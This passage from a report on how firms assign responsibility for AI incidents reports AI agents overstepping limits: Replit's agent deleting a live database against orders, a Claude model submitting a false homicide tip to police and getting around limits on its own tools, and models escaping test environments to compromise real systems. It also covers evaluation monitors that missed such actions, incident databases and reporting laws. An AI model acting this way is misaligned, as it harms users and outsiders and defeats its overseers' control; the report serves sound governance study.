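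Three parties had some influence over the outcome. Lemkin instructed the agent and gave it access to real records. Replit built the agent, ran the database and let the agent alter live data while it was still developing the app. The supplier of the language model behind the agent could in principle have trained the model to follow instructions more reliably. Each could have blamed another. Lemkin accepted that every tool has flaws, but asked how anyone could use this one for real work if it ignored orders and deleted the database. The Stack set his complaint beside Replit's documentation, which says that a rollback includes database changes. The product had given him different information, much as Air Canada's chatbot contradicted the page it linked to. It is hard to blame a customer for believing the product, although a critic could say that Lemkin should have read the manual.

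In practice the argument over responsibility was short. Replit's chief executive, Amjad Masad, wrote that the deletion was "unacceptable and should never be possible". SFist (2025) reports that he offered a refund. Within days he announced that Replit would automatically separate development databases from live ones. The company also improved its rollback system and began work on a mode in which the agent can plan but not change anything. The vendor took responsibility for both handling the incident and learning from it, and it acted quickly, although Lemkin's large social media audience may have helped.

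The case was also easy to assign because the app, the database and the agent were all on Replit. If Lemkin had kept his data with a separate cloud company, a fourth party would have been involved. The model supplier played no visible part in the response, and Replit did not need its help, because separating the databases protects customers regardless of which model the agent uses or why it misbehaves. This suggests that when an incident involves several parties, the duty to prevent a repeat should go to whoever can block the harm without first finding its cause.

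It is less clear whether anyone was responsible for preventing the deletion. Keeping live data separate from work in progress is an old precaution in software, but Replit did not enforce it automatically until after the deletion. Public information does not show whether nobody at Replit had that job or somebody had it and the company put other features first, so the gap in ownership is an inference.

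If Lemkin's company had been organised like a bank, the incident would have counted as a supplier incident, a cyber incident (because it destroyed information, even without an attacker) and an operational failure. Few banks would have called the agent a model, since it wrote code instead of producing estimates. For Replit, it was also a conduct matter, because a flawed product had harmed a customer. New categories would have added little. A written division of duties between user and vendor, like the shared responsibility model in cloud computing, might have helped more, because someone would have had to specify who keeps the agent away from live data, although a person building an app alone has no risk or compliance team to raise the question.

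### Claude's actions on real websites

The newest of the five cases is the hardest to place in any category. On 9 October 2026 the AI developer Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, a report on its Claude models. It groups the unintended actions into four kinds: running commands on an outside server, submitting sensitive forms on real websites, reaching restricted data, and getting around limits on one of the model's own tools. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. Anthropic judged that the cases it found had "minimal real-world impact".

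In one incident, on 18 July, an automated test required the model Claude Haiku 4.5 to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One was a Philadelphia police page with a form for tips about an unsolved homicide. The model submitted a false tip, posing as a possible witness who recalled somebody "matching the description", although the page contained no description. The police website marked the tip as spam and never forwarded it to officers, according to an Associated Press story in Fortune, *Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

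Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) reports that Anthropic found the tip in its own test logs on 28 September, 72 days later. CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026) confirms that Anthropic told the police on 7 October, 81 days after the event. The police called the delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

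Anthropic's test instructions forbade the model to buy anything, open or use accounts, give out personal data or make "destructive" submissions. But "the instructions did not rule out form submissions", according to the report quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic* (2026). An invented memory is not personal data in the usual sense, and whether a false tip is "destructive" depends on how the reader takes the word. No item on the list clearly covered the harm, just as an incident can fit none of the definitions of a firm's functions. Most of the other behaviour in the report involved a model working around a restriction, but in Philadelphia there was apparently none to work around.

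The tip also fits banks' risk categories badly. Anthropic reported no loss from it, so an operational risk team that records only losses would have had nothing to enter. The model wrote text and acted on a website, so it falls outside the American definition of a model. No supplier was involved, because Anthropic built the model and the police had no contract with the company. A security team might say that nobody had broken into anything, although it would view the commands on an outside server differently. Conduct risk is the closest match, but only under definitions that include harm to people who are not customers. The tip would not qualify under the European Banking Authority's narrower 2014 definition.

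The harm fell on outsiders who did not know that a test was taking place. Neither the police nor the victim's family had any way to detect that the tip came from an AI system, and only Anthropic held the logs. Whoever ran the test was the natural owner, as the business unit is in a bank, but the public accounts do not name anyone who had the duty to read the logs for effects on other people. The missing owner is therefore an inference from the delay. The monitoring may instead have had an owner who was looking for something else.

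Another Anthropic post, *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, gives some support to that second explanation. It describes automated monitors that read transcripts of recent internal evaluations of models Anthropic had not yet released, looking for models that escaped a closed test environment and for mistakes in how staff had set it up. Claude Haiku 4.5 was already on sale, and the Philadelphia test deliberately gave it access to real websites, so the false tip would have been outside the monitors' scope on both counts. If those monitors were the main safeguard, a check with a clear owner missed the tip because the check was defined too narrowly to cover it. This is a plausible reading of the two documents, but Anthropic has not said it is what happened.

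The evidence of a failed hand-off is firmer in a related case. On 30 July Anthropic disclosed that some of its models gained unauthorised access to real systems during cybersecurity tests. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reports that a misunderstanding between Anthropic and a testing partner had left the test environment connected to the internet. Each side of a contract can believe the other has done a task like keeping the environment offline.

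After finding the Philadelphia tip, Anthropic did more than that single case required. It notified each agency involved, briefed the White House and began to change the model's training. It also cut off live web access for its internal evaluations, according to *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* (Southern, 2026). This last measure is crude, but it works even if nobody has thought of a category for the next mistake.

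Of the five incidents, this is the one in which a different taxonomy would most plausibly have made a difference. If Anthropic had sorted test runs by whether they could affect outsiders, instead of by whether the model was new or had escaped, the Philadelphia run would have been among the first to check. The police might then have heard in July. The category alone would not have stopped the model from submitting the form, and it would have shortened the delay only if somebody had the time and the duty to read those runs.

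### The five incidents compared

The entries in each column apply to the firm named at the top, or in the Replit case to Lemkin's company, as the user. "Documented" means a regulator or tribunal made the finding, and "inferred" means the entry is a guess from what happened. Some entries, especially those for conduct and cyber risk, would change if the categories were defined more broadly or narrowly.

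| | Knight Capital | Air Canada | Arup | Replit's user | Anthropic (false tip) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Operational risk** | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Doubtful, no reported loss |
| **Model risk** | No | Unknown | No, the AI was the attacker's | No | No |
| **Conduct risk** | Yes, on a broad definition | Yes | No | No, but yes for Replit | Yes, on a broad definition |
| **Cyber risk** | Arguable | No | Arguable | Yes | Doubtful |
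| **Third-party risk** | No | Unknown | No | Yes | No |
| **Preventing** | No second check or duty to read warnings (documented); reviewers did their job badly (documented) | Lack of care (documented); missing owner (inferred) | Missing owner (inferred) | Missing owner at Replit (inferred) | Missing owner (inferred) |
| **Handling** | No procedure for disconnecting (documented) | Owner existed and refused to pay (documented) | Arup told the police the same month | Replit responded within days | Nobody noticed for 72 days; missing owner (inferred) |
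| **Learning** | Earlier loss led only to narrow fixes (documented) | Airline said it would update the chatbot; result unknown | Unknown | Replit separated the databases | Anthropic cut live web access and began to change training |
| **Would other categories have helped?** | Perhaps, after the 2011 loss | No | Unlikely | A little | Plausibly, by shortening the delay |

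## What AI incident databases can show about gaps

Four public databases of AI incidents are widely used: the AI Incident Database (AIID), the OECD's AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor, the AIAAIC Repository and MIT's AI Incident Tracker. They contain thousands of cases, which are useful for testing whether a firm's risk categories work. They don't show how common ownership gaps are, because none of them records which function inside an organisation was responsible.

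### What counts as an incident

The AIID is a public archive that contributors and editors build, mostly from news articles. *Editorial and Research Guide for the AI Incident Database* (Atherton and McGregor, 2026) defines an incident as an alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system is "implicated". A system is implicated if the harm probably would not have happened in much the same way without it. The editors record allegations and don't rule on whether they are true.

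The OECD, an intergovernmental body whose members are mostly rich countries, runs a monitor that labels AI incidents and hazards separately. Its *Overview and methodology of the AI Incidents and Hazards Monitor* defines an incident as an event that leads to injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of rights, or harm to property, communities or the environment, and a hazard as an event that could plausibly lead to one of these.

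AIAAIC (AI, Algorithmic and Automation Incidents and Controversies) defines an incident as a sudden event that "becomes public" and causes or potentially causes harm, as quoted in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026). A failure that a firm keeps private is therefore not an incident under this definition. The MIT tracker reclassifies the AIID's cases instead of collecting its own, so it uses the AIID's definition.

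Each definition would classify the false tip that Anthropic's model sent to the Philadelphia police differently. The AIID counts an event as a near harm only if something independent of the AI system prevented the damage, and the police website, which marked the tip as spam, seems to qualify. Under the OECD's definition, the tip is probably a hazard, unless the time the police spent on it counts as harm. Under AIAAIC's wording, it became an incident only when Anthropic disclosed it in October.

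The AIID counts an event as a near harm if a robot moves dangerously until a worker cuts the power, but usually not if the robot detects the fault and shuts itself down. This rule keeps trivial events out of the archive, but it also leaves out many cases in which a safeguard worked, which matters for anyone studying prevention.

Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, found no consensus definition of "AI incident" as of July 2025. Laws that require firms to report incidents mostly use even narrower definitions.

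### How cases get in

The AI Incident Database (AIID) depends on a small number of enthusiasts. *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring* (Mengesha, Owen and colleagues, 2026) counted 5,866 submissions, 4,932 of them from 123 named contributors. Most contributors submit stories they happen to read, and human editors then review them.

The OECD's process is mostly automatic. A news service scans more than 150,000 articles a day and groups those about the same event, and language models identify which events are incidents or hazards. The system adds articles to an event for four days, and the OECD warns that later ones will probably appear as separate events. This makes it harder to follow lawsuits and investigations, which usually take longer than four days.

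These methods produce very different totals. When Mengesha and colleagues compared the two databases, the AIID had 1,460 incidents and the OECD monitor had 9,218, plus 5,312 hazards. The monitor's entries can include duplicates and general articles about a problem, so it did not necessarily find six times as many separate harms. When the researchers searched it for American cases from 2025 in which chatbots had encouraged or failed to discourage self-harm, they found 77 matches, but only three individual cases remained after they removed the duplicates and general articles.

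The AIID has the opposite problem, because one entry can cover many people. The same search there found 12 matches for 2025, which a language model estimated to represent between 10,014 and 110,025 harmful conversations. Nearly all of these conversations came from two entries about whole groups of users or chatbots.

| Database | Harm that nearly happened | How it finds cases | How it classifies them |
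|---|---|---|---|
| AIID | Included if something outside the AI system prevented the harm | Contributors submit reports and editors review them | Several optional taxonomies |
| OECD monitor | Labelled separately as a hazard | Software collects news and language models select from it | Language models add the type and severity of harm, the industry, the country and who was affected |
| AIAAIC | Included | Curators use public sources and accept submissions | Curators record risk, harm, sector, system and governance |
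| MIT tracker | As in the AIID | Takes every case from the AIID | Language models assign cause, domain, severity and level of regulatory risk |

### What the taxonomies sort by

The AI Incident Database's *List of taxonomies* has three entries, and each sorts incidents by something different.

- **GMF (Goals, Methods, and Failures)** sorts by technical failure. A coder records what the system was for, such as face recognition, what technology it used, and what went wrong technically. Each label is marked "known" or "potential", depending on how good the evidence is.
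- **CSET**, named after Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, sorts by harm. It separates tangible harm, which requires an observable injury, loss or damage, from intangible harm. As the CSET report *Adding structure to AI Harm* explains, it also separates harm that occurred from harm that may yet occur.
- **MIT** has two parts. The causal part covers whether a human or an AI system caused the harm, whether it was intentional, and whether it came before or after the system's release. The domain part has seven subject areas, such as discrimination or malicious use, divided into 24 narrower ones.

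Risk managers use bow-tie diagrams, which put causes on the left and impacts on the right. GMF and the causal part of MIT's taxonomy belong on the left, and CSET belongs on the right. The domain part of MIT's taxonomy mixes causes and impacts. Its "discrimination and toxicity" category describes a harm, while "malicious actors" describes who caused it, so a racist deepfake could reasonably go under either.

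To classify the Replit agent's deletion of Jason Lemkin's database under GMF, a coder would probably record a tool for writing software, a language model, and a failure to follow instructions. Under CSET, the same coder would record property damage, and under MIT, an unintentional act by an AI system after its release, in the domain of system failures. These labels are accurate and could help someone design a safer agent, but they don't help establish whose job it was to keep the agent away from live data.

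Sidhu and colleagues found that no taxonomy has been applied across the whole AIID, but the MIT AI Risk Initiative states that a language model has classified every incident in it under the initiative's own two taxonomies. Both can be true if Sidhu and colleagues meant labels that people assigned or checked. In *How is AI harming us?*, the initiative cautions that nobody has completed a systematic validation of the automatic labels, and that readers should treat the trends in them as indicative.

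Incomplete labelling limits what anyone can conclude from the harm categories. The AI Incident Database shows results for 100 incidents from the near-miss field in an older version of the CSET taxonomy. Coders marked 41 as harm, 15 as near misses and 44 as unclear or unknown.

Sidhu and colleagues argue that the AIID should not choose a single taxonomy, because different taxonomies answer different questions and can coexist. The AIID's founders assumed that reasonable people would classify the same incident differently. Conflicting definitions of "incident" do cause trouble, however, because a definition determines who has to report what.

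This is a good argument about records, but it does not apply to ownership. A bank loses nothing by labelling the tampered-document incident as a prompt injection, a financial loss and a malicious act. But if a different department handles each label, their responsibilities overlap and the bank needs a rule for who leads. The sensible arrangement is to use one taxonomy for assigning incidents and as many others as the analysts want for studying them.

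Sidhu and colleagues also point out that taxonomies based on technology quickly become outdated. Most incidents would now fall under "other" in a taxonomy designed before transformers, the type of neural network behind today's language models.

### Whether any database records the responsible function

The AIID has fields for the developer, the deployer, the harmed parties and the systems involved. It defines the deployer as whoever selected, operated or authorised the system, which in practice usually means a whole company, agency or law firm. The older CSET taxonomy had a more promising field, "party responsible for AI system", but coders filled it with company names such as Google (19 incidents), Amazon (7) and Tesla (5). *Why We Need to Know More* (2022) compares databases and lists "operator(s)" as AIAAIC's equivalent field. The OECD monitor records who was affected and in which industry,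 and the MIT tracker records only whether a human or an AI system was the cause.

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) presents a taxonomy, based on 202 AI incidents, that covers causes and responsible entities as well as types of incident. But it relies on public accounts, and a reporter covering a bank chatbot's mistake rarely knows whether the compliance team or the technology department had agreed to check its answers.

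For the same reason, adding a field called "responsible function" would achieve little. Atherton and McGregor tell editors to leave a name out when the sources do not support it, so most entries would be blank. In *The Agent Incident Registry*, Kumar, HN and colleagues (2026) report no statistics on financial losses or on whether safety controls worked, because too few of the sources for their database of AI agent failures mentioned them.

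The databases contain some indirect evidence of how companies handle incidents and whether they learn from them. The AIID records responses to an incident, including containment, correction, compensation and changes in governance. It also marks "variants", which are separate incidents with the same system, similar causes and similar harms. A company with many variants and no recorded response has probably not learned from the first incident. This could mean that nobody had the job of learning from it, or that somebody had the job and did it badly, as Knight Capital's reviewers did. Looking for variants would also have missed Knight's failure to learn, because its 2011 and 2012 losses involved different systems.

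In *When AI Fails, What Works?*, Popchanovska, Gjorgjevikj and colleagues (2026) studied responses on a larger scale. They collected 9,705 news articles about AI incidents from the OECD, AIAAIC and MIT, and extracted explicit mitigation actions from 6,893 of them. They had to add four categories to an existing list of mitigations, including "avoidance and denial". Someone may still have acted in the incidents covered by the other 2,812 articles (29%), because an article written the day after an incident cannot include a correction made the following month, and a firm can fix a problem without telling a journalist.

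### Newer schemes

The framework by Mengesha and colleagues classifies trends instead of single incidents. An analyst first writes a precise question about who is at risk, what exposes them, which harm to count and over what period, then estimates the harm and the exposure in two periods. When exposure is rising, the trend is "escalating" if harm per use is also rising and "mitigating" if harm per use is falling. Two more categories cover falling exposure, and another covers trends that are unclear from the data.

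The method avoids the common mistake of comparing incident counts without adjusting for use. Reported crashes involving American driverless cars rose from 537 in 2024 to 1,021 in 2025, but the researchers estimate that the cars drove more than three times as far, so crashes per mile fell by about 40%. Showing that ownership gaps are becoming more common would require a similar adjustment, because firms use far more AI than they did two years ago.

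The researchers consulted 42 people who work on AI risk and surveyed 44 to find out whether professionals wanted such a tool. Twenty-nine people took part in both. In the survey, 90% rated the project's aims as needed or greatly needed, 80% said they would use the methods themselves, and 95% said they would use other people's results if the work was sound.

Seven of those consulted and nine of the survey respondents worked in financial services. This group rated the need to track change over time higher than any other sector did, and reported the most difficulty with current monitoring. Some compliance teams relied on news links that colleagues shared informally. Nine people are too few to represent an industry, and people who agree to discuss a new tool with its designers are likely to be keen on it, but the complaint about news links is specific enough to take seriously.

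The databases would not have helped these compliance teams much. The researchers searched them for data breaches at large financial firms caused by attackers who used AI. They found one match in the AI Incident Database (AIID) for the first year and two for the second, and three and four in the OECD monitor. They concluded that the trend could not be classified.

Kumar and colleagues' registry covers only AI agents. They collected 602 candidate reports from 17 kinds of source and merged duplicates, leaving 487 records. They compared each record with a list of ten security risks for AI agents from OWASP, a non-profit that publishes software security guidance, and marked 36 records, or 7%, as outside the list's scope.

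Marking such records openly is better practice than forcing them into the nearest category. But the 7% doesn't measure how many agent incidents the list fails to describe. OWASP's list is for software agents, and the registry also includes physical machines, so many of the 36 may be robots or vehicles outside the list's scope. The other 451 records all received at least one category, which could mean that the list is complete or that the matching rules were loose. It is hard to tell which, because the second reviewer could see the first one's labels, and Kumar and colleagues rightly report no agreement figure.

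The scheme closest to a bank's needs is a template for the US financial sector by the consultancy Oxford Economics and the technology company HCLTech. HCLTech's *Measuring AI Incidents and Impacts in the US Financial Sector* sorts incidents into five types: operational breakdowns, mistakes by decision-support tools, irregular trading, fraud or misuse, and compliance or privacy breaches. Alfi and Cone (2026), in *Mapping the unknown*, add that the template covers causes, impacts and other details, including the area of the business that uses the AI. This last detail comes closer to naming an owner than anything in the other schemes, but it identifies the unit that used the system, not the function that should have overseen it.

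The five types overlap. The tampered-document incident, for example, was misuse by an attacker, an operational failure and arguably a compliance failure. Alfi and Cone acknowledge that they have not yet tested the framework with people in the industry.

### How to test a taxonomy on incidents

A firm can find out how well its categories work by trying them on a sample of incidents:

1. Write down each function's definition and threshold as they stand, and don't change them during the test.
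2. Draw incidents at random, without regard to how anyone has classified them before.
3. Give two people the same reports. Working alone, each lists every function that should accept the incident and then names the one that should lead, or answers "none".
4. Before the two people compare notes, calculate the share of incidents with no function, the share with several, and how often the coders agreed on who should lead.
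5. Have the coders discuss each disagreement and write down what caused it.

An incident that fits only "other" should count as having no function, unless somebody has a duty to read what is filed there.

Suppose a firm asks two coders which of three functions should lead on each of 100 incidents. Each coder names compliance 25 times, information security 25 times and vendor management 25 times, and answers "none" for the other 25. Each also finds that more than one function fits in 30 cases. The two coders give the same answer about who should lead in 70 cases. The firm would report 25% with no function, 30% with several, and 70% agreement.

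The 70% is flattering, because two people who answered at random would sometimes agree by luck. Cohen's kappa is a standard measure that corrects for this. The chance that both coders pick compliance at random is 0.25 × 0.25, or 0.0625. The same is true of the other three answers, so they would agree by chance 25% of the time. Kappa compares the agreement above chance with the most that was possible:

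κ = (observed − chance) / (1 − chance) = (0.70 − 0.25) / (1 − 0.25) = 0.45 / 0.75 = 0.60

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. On a common scale, 0.60 is at the top of the "moderate" range.

The correction for chance matters most when one category is very broad. If each coder answered "operational risk" 80 times and "none" 20 times, they would agree by chance 68% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²). The same 70% agreement would then give a kappa of only 0.06. A bank whose staff put almost everything under operational risk could therefore report high agreement that is barely better than chance.

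Published tests of this kind are small. For the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026), two reviewers with backgrounds in AI research independently classified ten incidents under five taxonomies. For the two taxonomies with ordered categories, the team measured agreement using a weighted kappa, which penalises large disagreements more than small ones. The kappa was 0.31 for severity of harm and 0.56 for level of risk under the EU's AI Act. These figures are rough because, with ten incidents, changing one answer can move the simple agreement rate by ten percentage points.

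The MIT test could not have found incidents that fit no category, because the team sampled at least one incident from each of its own seven domains and required a single answer in each taxonomy. The team suggests scoring every category for relevance instead, which would reveal overlaps. A firm should draw its sample before anyone classifies the incidents, to avoid the same problem.

Mengesha and colleagues used more raters but asked them a narrower question, whether an incident matched a given description. The average kappa between human raters was 0.56 for injuries and damage involving driverless cars and 0.68 for harmful chatbot conversations. Agreement between a language model and the humans was slightly higher on both topics, though the samples were too small to show that the model was as reliable as the human raters. If larger tests confirm the result, a firm could use a model to classify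 thousands of cases and have people check the difficult ones.

### What disagreement between coders means

If two careful coders read the same definitions and assign an incident to different functions, the managers of those functions may also disagree, and each could decline the incident in good faith. A low kappa is therefore a sign that ownership could be disputed, and it would be useful for those managers to discuss the incidents on which coders disagree.

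Coders also disagree for reasons other than gaps between categories, so their disagreement doesn't prove that a gap exists. The MIT team mentions reviewers' differing experience, incomplete reports, and taxonomies that require a lot of judgement. Paeth, Atherton and colleagues (2024) argue in *Lessons for Editors of AI Incidents from the AI Incident Database* that some uncertainty about an incident's cause, severity and technical details is unavoidable. Two coders may disagree about whether an attacker was involved only because the journalist didn't know, even though the firm's security team might settle the question in an hour.

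The coders' disagreement also makes no difference if the firm already has a rule for who leads.

High agreement between coders can also be misleading. Both coders may name compliance, while the compliance team turns the case down because it is busy or reads its own threshold differently. The coders may also agree that no function fits, which raises kappa even though it is the worst result for the firm. The firm should therefore report the share of cases with no function and the share with several alongside kappa.

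To learn whether the coders' disagreements matter in practice, the firm could check how its departments handled the disputed incidents. If departments passed these incidents to one another more often than the rest, or took longer to act on them, the categories are probably part of the reason. If departments handled them as quickly as the rest, managers may be settling ownership informally.

### Why unowned harms may never reach a database

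Mengesha and colleagues describe six stages that an incident must pass before it appears in a public database. Somebody has to detect the harm, recognise that AI was involved, record it, and pass the record to someone who reports it. The database then has to pick up the report, and the report has to fit the database's definition of an incident. Dramatic harm to an English-speaking consumer often passes all six stages, but less visible harm, such as a credit model penalising certain postcodes in a country where few people speak English, seldom does.

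Ownership affects the first four stages because owners are the ones who detect, recognise, record and report harms. As an invented example, suppose half of all AI harms have an owner and an 80% chance of passing each stage, while the other half have no owner and a 50% chance. About 41% of the owned harms would pass all four stages (0.8⁴), but only 6% of the unowned ones (0.5⁴). Unowned harms would then make up half of all harms but only 13% of reported ones. A modest difference at each stage can therefore lead to a large undercount of unowned harms.

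The databases could also overcount harms that have no owner. A customer whom every department ignores may go to a journalist or a court, while a firm that has put someone capable in charge of the problem may fix it before anyone outside notices. Jake Moffatt's case became famous because Air Canada refused to pay. Nobody knows whether this overcounting outweighs the undercounting, so researchers cannot simply adjust the databases' figures.

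Media attention also changes. The OECD's *AI incidents analysis and trends* reports that the number of incidents in its monitor is rising, but their share of AI-related news events is stable. The increase may reflect more news about AI rather than more harm per use. Registries of security flaws are similarly biased towards whatever researchers are looking for. In Kumar and colleagues' registry, 285 of the 487 records came from research demonstrations or people who reported a flaw responsibly, and only five of those involved actual harm.

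Records of near misses are even scarcer. Sidhu and colleagues note that mature high-risk industries monitor near misses systematically, while AI has no widely adopted equivalent. This especially limits the study of ownership, because a near miss can reveal that a task is unassigned before anyone is harmed. The 97 emails that nobody at Knight Capital was required to read would have been such a warning if the firm had noticed them before the market opened.

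The most useful evidence is in internal records. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, argue that investigators need information that public databases usually lack: an agent's activity logs, documentation about the system, and details of the tools the agent used. They cite a method from aviation that classifies the causes of accidents at four levels. An ownership gap would show up at two of them, unsafe supervision and organisational influence. Activity logs alone would not reveal the gap, because they don't record who was supposed to be watching the agent.

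Sidhu and colleagues want firms to also record their oversight structures and how staff approve decisions and escalate problems, so that investigators can see whether a gap in procedure contributed to an incident. Few outsiders will ever see such records from a bank. HCLTech reports that an analysis of companies' filings with the US markets regulator found no explicit references to AI incidents. ORX's shared loss data comes from inside banks but covers only the banks' own losses.

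A firm has better material for finding its own gaps than any researcher does. It can draw a test sample from complaints, help-desk tickets and security alerts, including those that staff closed without action, and then check who dealt with each one.

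## Reporting laws and insurance policies as further sets of categories

A firm that has settled who should deal with an incident still has to work out which authorities to tell and which insurer, if any, will pay. Reporting laws and insurance policies have their own definitions and thresholds, and one incident can meet several of them or none. Other firms can't learn from an incident that no authority hears about, and the firm itself or its customers bear any loss that no policy covers.

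### Four reporting laws

Three EU laws and one California law could apply to an AI incident at a bank or one of its suppliers. Article 73 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" AI systems, a legal class that includes systems for recruitment and credit assessment. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) covers technology incidents at financial firms, and the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers breaches of personal data. California's SB 53 covers the developers of frontier models, which are the most powerful general-purpose AI models.

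| Law | Who must report | Trigger | Deadline | Recipient |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 73 | Providers of high-risk AI systems | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; breach of laws protecting fundamental rights; serious harm to property or the environment | 2 days for infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 otherwise | National market surveillance authority, or the EU's AI Office for some systems |
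| DORA | Banks and other financial firms | A "major" technology incident | First notice within 4 hours of classifying the incident as major, and normally within 24 hours of noticing it; two fuller reports later | Financial supervisor |
| GDPR, Article 33 | The organisation that decides how to use the data | A breach of personal data, unless it is unlikely to put people at risk | 72 hours | Data protection authority |
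| SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | One of four kinds of "critical safety incident" | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | California's Office of Emergency Services, or an appropriate authority in the 24-hour cases |

The law firm Latham & Watkins explains that Article 73 places the duty on the provider, the company that develops a system or sells it under its own name. A bank that buys a recruitment tool is only a "deployer", but it would also be the provider if it had built the tool itself.

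DORA has the most measurable trigger. *Stress-testing AI incident escalation* (Gomez, Harré and colleagues, 2026) lists several of its thresholds: more than 10% of users or 100,000 clients affected, a duration of more than 24 hours, effects in at least two EU countries, and a cost of more than €100,000. A bank normally has to report an incident that affects a critical service and crosses at least two thresholds. Repeated complaints from different clients also count as crossing one threshold, because they damage the bank's reputation. A successful malicious break-in that could lead to a loss of data is enough by itself.

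SB 53 has the narrowest triggers. Sidhu and colleagues list four, three of which require harm: death or injury from tampering with or theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the model), death or injury from loss of control of a model, and harm from a "catastrophic risk". Gomez and colleagues give the threshold for catastrophe as more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in damage. The fourth trigger is a model deceiving its developer to escape the developer's controls, in a way that clearly increases catastrophic risk. New York has adopted the same definition.

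The three EU deadlines run from when the firm becomes aware of the incident, so poor ownership inside a firm can delay their start. In the tampered-document case, the bank could have argued that it knew of no attack until somebody connected the savers' complaints to the document. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of generative AI cloud services in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. A firm that depends on people to notice problems needs to make somebody responsible for passing the information on.

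Because reporting deadlines differ, it is also risky to use one as a rule of thumb. According to Agent Liability EU, a compliance guide, many compliance teams treat the GDPR's 72 hours as a benchmark for AI incidents. A report filed at 72 hours would meet the AI Act's 10-day and 15-day deadlines but miss the two-day one.

### Which duties apply in December 2026

DORA, the GDPR and SB 53 are all in force. Article 73's status is less clear because the EU changed the AI Act's timetable in July 2026. According to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026), the rules for uses such as recruitment and credit assessment will start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, and those for AI in regulated products on 2 August 2028.

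The amendment, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), postpones only three sections of the Act's third chapter. Article 73, which covers incident reporting, is in a later chapter. Holistic AI's *Article 113* reproduces the amended timetable, under which provisions without their own date apply from 2 August 2026. Article 73 has no date of its own, so on a literal reading it already applies. Digital Policy Alert, which tracks technology laws, records that it began to apply on that day to AI in some regulated products. But the law firm Pinsent Masons (2026), writing before the amendment was final, treated incident reporting as one of the delayed rules.

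The second reading probably describes the practical position better. The article that defines which systems are high-risk is in one of the postponed sections, so the class of systems that Article 73 covers does not legally exist until December 2027. A deployer's duty to tell the provider about a serious incident is in another postponed section, so a provider with a duty to report an incident might never learn of it. The EU also grouped Article 73 with the postponed requirements when it decided what the separate rules for AI in machinery must contain by August 2028. A court could still disagree, so a cautious provider would report a death anyway.

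In September 2025, the European Commission's *AI Act* (2025) announced a draft of official guidance that might have settled the question. Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from August 2026, but the Commission does not appear to have published it by early December. The law firm DLA Piper (2025) reports broad industry criticism that the Act leaves many terms in the definition of a serious incident vague or undefined.

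A separate reporting duty for developers of large models is clearly in force. According to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*, Article 55 requires providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to report serious incidents to the AI Office "without undue delay". The National Law Review confirms that the amendment did not postpone the duties on these models. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the AI Office gained the power to enforce these duties on 2 August 2026 and sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

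In July 2026 OpenAI's models escaped a test environment during an internal cybersecurity evaluation and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI reported the incident to the AI Office. Herbosch (2026) argues in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* that the Act required this report but may not require one for similar incidents in future. According to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), the Commission asked OpenAI and Anthropic in November how many incidents they had had, where the EU was affected and what they had changed. Regulators can therefore learn about incidents by asking, but only if they suspect that something has happened.

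### How many reports one incident needs

The table below takes the tampered-document incident through the four laws and then makes it progressively worse. The answers for DORA are judgement calls.

| Version of the incident | DORA | GDPR | AI Act, Article 73 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The document arrives through an ordinary upload form | Arguable | No | No | No |
| The attacker uses a stolen password to enter the bank's systems and plant it | Probably | No | No | No |
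| The attacker also gets the chatbot to reveal customers' account details | Probably | Yes | No | No |
| The attacker instead tampers with a credit-scoring system the bank built, which leaks applicants' details and rejects people because of their ethnic origin | Probably | Yes | Yes, once the high-risk rules apply | No |

In the first version, the €45,000 cost is below DORA's financial threshold, and few savers were affected. But the wrong answers may have continued for more than 24 hours, and several savers complained, so the incident could cross two other thresholds. The bank would also have to decide whether the chatbot supports a critical service. The incident needs one report or none, depending on how the bank reads the rules.

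The GDPR does not apply to the first two versions because product documents contain no personal data. Article 73 does not apply to a customer-service chatbot because it is not a high-risk system, and a small financial loss is not one of the Act's serious harms. SB 53 does not apply because the bank does not develop frontier models. The company that made the underlying model might, but nobody died or was injured.

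The last version needs three reports, with different deadlines and contents. DORA's first notice could be due within hours, when the bank may know only that someone entered its systems. The data protection authority would want to know whose details leaked. The AI Act report would have to cover the discrimination, which might take weeks of analysis to find.

The recruitment assistant that left out applicants' explanations for career breaks shows the opposite pattern. None of the bank's functions had to accept the incident. But the bank built the tool and recruitment is a high-risk use, so once the high-risk rules apply, the bank would have to report the omissions under Article 73 if they amounted to unlawful discrimination. A reporting law can therefore force a firm to find an owner for an incident that its own categories don't cover, although somebody first has to notice the discrimination.

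EU lawmakers have tried to limit the duplication. A&O Shearman's *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* explains that under the draft, incidents involving AI in financial services need an extra AI Act report only if they affect fundamental rights, as a discriminatory loan decision does. As with the banks' rule for losses that involve both credit and operational risk, the firm knows in advance which set of rules takes priority.

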